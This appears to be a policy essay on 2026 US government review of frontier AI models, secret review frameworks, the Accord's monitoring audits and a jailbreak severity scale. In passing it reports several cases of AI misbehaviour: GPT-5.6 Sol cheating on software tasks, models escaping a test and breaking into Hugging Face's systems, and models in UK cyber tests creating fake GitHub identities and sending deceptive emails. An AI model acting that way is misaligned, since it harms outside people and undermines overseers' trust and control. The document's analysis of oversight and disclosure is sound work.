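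OpenAI complied and began a limited preview on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reported that there would be 20 partners and that Sam Altman had told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* described this more mildly, saying the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. Federal records support Altman's version. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), they include 28 messages to AI companies, the earliest dated 25 June, that identify partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

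The public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. It isn't clear who decided to release it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government* credits the Commerce Department, acting after further tests by CAISI, while Holmberg's (2026) *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* credits the White House, though both cite Axios.

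This went better than the withdrawal of Fable 5. No customer lost a tool already in use, and OpenAI's engineers could deal with officials' concerns before the launch. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth", and he called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). His praise is some evidence that the testers were competent, though it is weaker because he needed the same officials' goodwill for his next model.

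OpenAI could hardly have refused, because Lutnick had shut down a rival's product two weeks earlier. The company said in its announcement that it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders.

Outsiders still can't judge whether the delay was worthwhile, because neither officials nor OpenAI have explained what the testers found or what the company changed. GPT-5.6 was below the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's published standard. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not build a complete working attack by itself. Officials evidently used a different, probably stricter, standard.

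The public learned more from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that METR found GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same environment. A benchmark of hacking ability isn't designed to detect such cheating, so a model could pass the government's review and still behave in ways its users would want to know about.

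### The framework that officials won't publish

The June order also called for a written framework setting out how these reviews would work. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline and went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies at the White House on 4 August.

The public knows about its contents only through leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either phrase. During the review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs who uses it and limits its own employees' access. Several officials share the work and encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. Testing a nearly finished model shows what customers will get but leaves little time to fix serious problems before the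 planned launch.

The framework's limits on employees' use of models might have been popular. Companies often use their strongest models internally before anyone outside has checked them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, describes this as a blind spot in many earlier proposals for governing AI. The problem became urgent in July, when OpenAI models, including an unreleased one, escaped from a test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. By keeping the framework secret, the administration gave up the credit for a rule that addressed the problem.

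Open-weight models are exempt from the review, including Chinese models that officials worry about, although those developers were never likely to volunteer for a review in Washington. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported a day later that the administration was considering extending the review to open models.

The June order classifies the benchmark and the threshold for coverage but not the framework. When Axios asked about the difference, an official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials have also cited national security and the fact that the document was still changing.

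Protect Democracy, a non-profit that litigates against the government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It argued in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the value of these records was "measured in weeks", because new models were already going through the review and Congress was about to decide on related legislation.

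On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which run to 60 pages, including seven for the framework itself. Its lawyers relied partly on the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified information, even though the official quoted in August had implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or it may contain some classified passages, in which case it is hard to see why they could not black those out and release the rest. They also withheld as privileged advice a draft executive order from May, which they identified as the document covering the programme's legal authority.

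Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims by early November, and the government does not appear to have published the framework since. CBS News reported in September that neither the companies nor the administration must release the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. Altman chose to announce that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model.

### What the secrecy protects and what it costs

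Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. If developers knew the benchmark's questions, they could train their models on the answers, and the scores would no longer reliably measure what the models can do. A developer who knew the exact threshold could also tune a model to score just below it. The government told Protect Democracy that the names of trusted partners may come from companies' confidential customer lists. A list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would also be useful to spies.

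None of these reasons for secrecy applies to the testing procedure. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". On 9 September, 28 organisations made a similar distinction in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that the government could withhold some portions but wanted it to publish the standards, requirements and structure. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that opposes most regulation, to Public Citizen, a left-leaning consumer group. They predicted "a loss of public trust" but had not measured it.

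In August, five Democratic senators had asked for more in the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026): public standards, a way for companies to rebut a finding, a role for independent experts, and an explanation of how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk. They also asked what legal authority officials rely on when they tell companies to modify their models, and how officials record these requests. These questions apply to the "many changes" in GPT-5.6. The senators offered to receive sensitive answers in a classified annex.

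The senators warned that customers who can't predict when the government will restrict an American model may choose a Chinese one, but their evidence is weak. They pointed out that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June order, but share prices can rise for many reasons. They also noted that the company that OpenAI's models broke into had to use a Chinese model to investigate, because the safeguards on American ones got in the way. Strict safeguards caused that problem, but publishing the framework wouldn't have solved it.

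Allies' simpler complaint is that they don't know whether the framework includes them. Axios could not establish in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The June order had cut allies off without warning, so this would have been one of the first things they looked for in the framework.

Critics also argue that secret rules favour large firms. Ashley Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the talks. Stan (2026) writes in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* that the big companies are the ones that have read the rules. Nolan reports concern that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

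Both effects are plausible, but nobody has shown either in sales or investment figures. Being left out also has an advantage, because a company with a weaker or open model avoids the 30-day wait. Secrecy probably does the most harm to a company that is about to catch up with the leaders, because it needs to know early whether its next model will be covered and can't look up the answer. The June order lets developers ask the government about a model still in development, but this helps only if they get an answer in time.

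### The Accord of 29 September

After several companies' AI agents broke into outside systems over the summer, the White House added a second voluntary arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists four layers of protection: each company monitors its models during training and use, sets up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hires an independent auditor to check it again, and has an independent committee of its board receive the reports.

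The Accord is public, unlike the framework, so outsiders can hold the companies to it. But the reports go no further than the board, so people who don't trust AI companies would have to trust a committee of those companies' directors and an auditor the companies pay. The Accord also has no formal enforcement. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) quotes Trump calling the pact "morally binding".

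An AI developer's public promise of an audit could indirectly acquire some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has opened an investigation into several AI developers. A company that promised an audit and then skipped it would risk action by the commission.

On 3 December the White House announced a timetable, CNA reported. The companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a process for their internal controls by 31 December. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have the board committees meet by the same day. Journalists will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not what the auditor found unless somebody publishes it.

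### Two government testers

An official tester that published its own findings would reduce the need to rely on company boards. CAISI, which became CAISSI in the autumn, instead stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials said in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The centre hired and fired a director within days in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has been filling in since.

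| | US centre (CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million | £66 million |
| Place in government | Commerce Department, with informal reporting to the White House | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Power to demand access to models | None | None |
| Published test results in late 2026 | Stopped | Yes |

An expert body protects trust mainly when the public believes it could contradict the government. A centre that has no permanent director and reports informally to the White House is badly placed to do that, however good its engineers are. Some people still see an advantage in the new reporting line, because a centre with the president's attention might get more money and influence. Such a centre might also have been able to warn Lutnick in June if the evidence was weak.

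Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist about to join the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. If testers check only whether an agent booked the right flight, they can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. A small centre has to invent testing methods while also testing each new model.

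The British institute publishes at least some results that are awkward for the companies it depends on. In December, for example, it found that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the institute's hardest cyberattack test in a few hours, and OpenAI had to respond in public.

The institute has also disclosed failures in its own testing. In August it reported that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Nolan recounts that the models created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards. It admitted that its researchers did not fully understand why the models had chosen real targets, and it began building new controls.

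A tester that worked entirely in secret could have hidden this. The institute disclosed it and so exposed itself to criticism, which makes its favourable findings more credible. But the institute depends on companies' goodwill for access, so it may hesitate to publish a very damaging result, and outsiders can't tell what it has withheld. No one has measured whether its openness makes the British public trust it more.

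### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Testers, companies and officials also need a common way to describe what they find. In June they argued about whether a jailbreak was "narrow" or "serious" without an agreed meaning for either word. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its five levels are none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) and critical (CJS-4), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level names match those that security specialists already use to rate ordinary software flaws.

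In the draft that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return, a scorer adds up points on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
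- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which scorers can raise but not lower. They may do so, for example, if the developer has no quick fix or if the model has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a researcher discovers a way of wording requests that makes a model find a type of memory error no other public model can find. The method works on eight of the ten programs she tries and takes a day of skilled prompting each time. Only she and the developer know about it.

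| Situation | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Effect on the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reports it privately | High | Medium: many programs, one type of flaw | Low | Zero | Probably somewhere in the middle |
| Somebody posts it online with a script that automates the prompting | High | Medium | High | Highest | Rises |
| Other widely available models can find the same errors | Zero | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | Falls to CJS-0 |

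The model behaves the same way in all three rows. Anthropic illustrates the last change with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that was made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led the model to find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been severe, but one that did so today would score zero because every scanner already detects it.

The draft explains the scores much more clearly than what should follow from them. Anthropic promises to start deploying first countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. It has also set up a reporting channel for researchers and is creating a team to monitor such channels around the clock. The lower levels have no fixed response, and the scale does not bind governments.

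Governments could set a response for each CJS level. They might leave CJS-0 and CJS-1 findings to the developer, require a report within a few days for CJS-2, ask for limits on the affected feature at CJS-3, and reserve emergency orders for CJS-4. Publishing these steps in advance matters more than exactly what they are, because a developer could then report a minor flaw without wondering whether it would lose the whole product.

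The first criterion is the most contentious because it favors Anthropic's position in the June dispute. Amazon's finding would have scored zero based on Anthropic's own test results. A fair scorer would first have to try the technique on harder targets, because otherwise the scale doesn't account for the power of the model behind the safeguards, which is what officials feared.

Measuring a jailbreak's severity against what rival models can already do could cause scores to fall while the total danger rises. As every company releases stronger models, more dangerous abilities become "widely available", and jailbreaks that unlock them score zero. A government would need a separate measure of the dangerous abilities available across the whole market.

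Discoverability scores can also be too low. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets no points, but a foreign intelligence service may have found it independently and would not announce it. Scorers should therefore treat a low score as a guess.

### Who should do the scoring

The companies that drafted the scale have an interest in the results. A developer would like its own model to score low, and its rivals might like it to score high. Amazon, which already had conflicting interests in June, helped write the scale. The criteria may still be sound, and the people who build safeguards know most about how they fail, but none of these companies should make the final decision on a score that could take a product off the market.

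CAISSI is the obvious alternative in the United States, but its present position makes it a weak one. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-sponsors a bill on frontier AI, wants oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". A bill from Senator Mark Warner, also a Democrat, would instead require review by the NSA. The NSA knows the most about hacking, but it has the least experience explaining its work to the public.

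In July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an independent testing body modelled partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), the industry would pay for it, and passing its tests might eventually become a condition for releasing a model in the United States. Industry money would solve CAISSI's budget problem, but the largest developers would then be the largest funders of the body testing their models. Private evaluators already face this difficulty, because AI companies can limit their access and do without their evaluations, according to the Associated Press.

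It would be safer for the developer and an outside body to each score a finding without seeing the other's result, then publish both levels. If they agreed, people would have good reason to believe the score. If one gave CJS-1 and the other CJS-4, officials would know before acting that the facts were still in dispute.

Researchers should also test whether the scale works. They could give the same 20 old jailbreaks to several teams and compare their ratings. If competent teams often differed by two levels, a government couldn't fairly use the scale to trigger any action.

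### How a rival's finding should reach a government

Software security has handled this kind of discovery for decades through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes after a deadline. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45 days, and Google's Project Zero team allows 90. This gives the maker time to repair the flaw before attackers read about it. Without a deadline, the maker could keep the flaw secret forever and would have little reason to hurry.

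In 2025 Google's Project Zero began announcing, about a week after reporting each software flaw to the vendor, which product was affected and when the disclosure deadline would expire. It gives no technical details at that stage. An AI agency could likewise tell the public that a finding exists without describing the technique.

Jailbreaks need a different disclosure deadline from ordinary flaws. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can update the safeguards for everyone at once, so 90 days would usually be too generous. But it may never block the jailbreak completely, and the same technique may work on other companies' models, so publishing the full technique on a fixed date could do harm even after the first company had fixed it. The deadline should instead apply to publishing the jailbreak's severity, how long the developer took to fix it and whether the fix held. Telling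 the developer first achieves much less for open-weight models, because users can keep running the old version indefinitely.

A chief executive passed Amazon's report to cabinet members by telephone, without any such routine. The June order created a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in ordinary software, but not for jailbreaks. Officials named it GOLD EAGLE and have since scaled it back to an existing disclosure platform, according to a September briefing from Faegre Drinker (2026). Commentators doubted whether the platform's operators could handle the number of flaws that AI now finds, and worried that a single store of unrepaired flaws would itself be a target.

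A jailbreak channel could be much smaller. For minor findings, telling the developer first, as is usual, is enough. If a finding looks high or critical in severity, the finder should send the same written report to the developer and to a technical office in government at the same time. A developer preparing a launch or a share sale might be tempted to play down a serious flaw, and the government might have to warn hospitals or banks before the fix is ready.

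The finder should declare any commercial interest. The office would then try to reproduce the finding on the model and its closest rivals, score it, and send the result to political leaders. If a chief executive called a cabinet secretary about a finding, the secretary could refer it to the office and, a day or two later, act on the office's result rather than on the conversation alone.

To keep companies reporting, a government could commit to using the mildest response its published scale allows. Developers could check over time whether it kept the commitment.

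### What to publish and what to withhold

Most tests and jailbreak reports contain several kinds of information that need different treatment. People arguing about secrecy often assume instead that officials must either release or withhold the whole document.

| Subject | Public | Vetted reviewers | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Criteria, steps, deadlines, legal basis, who decides | Exact threshold for coverage | |
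| Tests | Dangers tested, outcome, comparison with rival models | Full results and transcripts | Benchmark questions still in use |
| Jailbreaks | Number reported, severity levels, days to repair | The original report and the developer's reply | Working instructions |
| Trusted partners | How many, and how officials choose them | Names | Details of partners' own systems |
| Restrictions | Type of danger, short reasons, end date | The evidence | Identities of intelligence sources |

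Vetted reviewers would include security-cleared experts, members of the relevant congressional committees and any judge hearing a challenge. When a decision depends on working instructions, these reviewers should be able to see them under tighter controls. Even a weekly total identifies a company if it is the only one with a model under review, so officials might publish totals every three months instead.

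Evidence for these practices is uneven. Experiments on communicating about vaccines and official statistics suggest that giving specific reasons and numerical ranges does little to reduce trust in an agency and can protect that trust later. Coordinated disclosure has a long record in software, but nobody has tested a version for jailbreaks. In some polls, people prefer independent reviewers to government and industry, and in some mathematical models, visible checking keeps regulators careful. Nobody has compared public trust in an AI agency before and after it gained an independent reviewer.

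The severity scale and the Accord's audits are plausible but unproven. Both could produce evidence within a year if the companies publish their scores and at least a summary of the auditors' findings.
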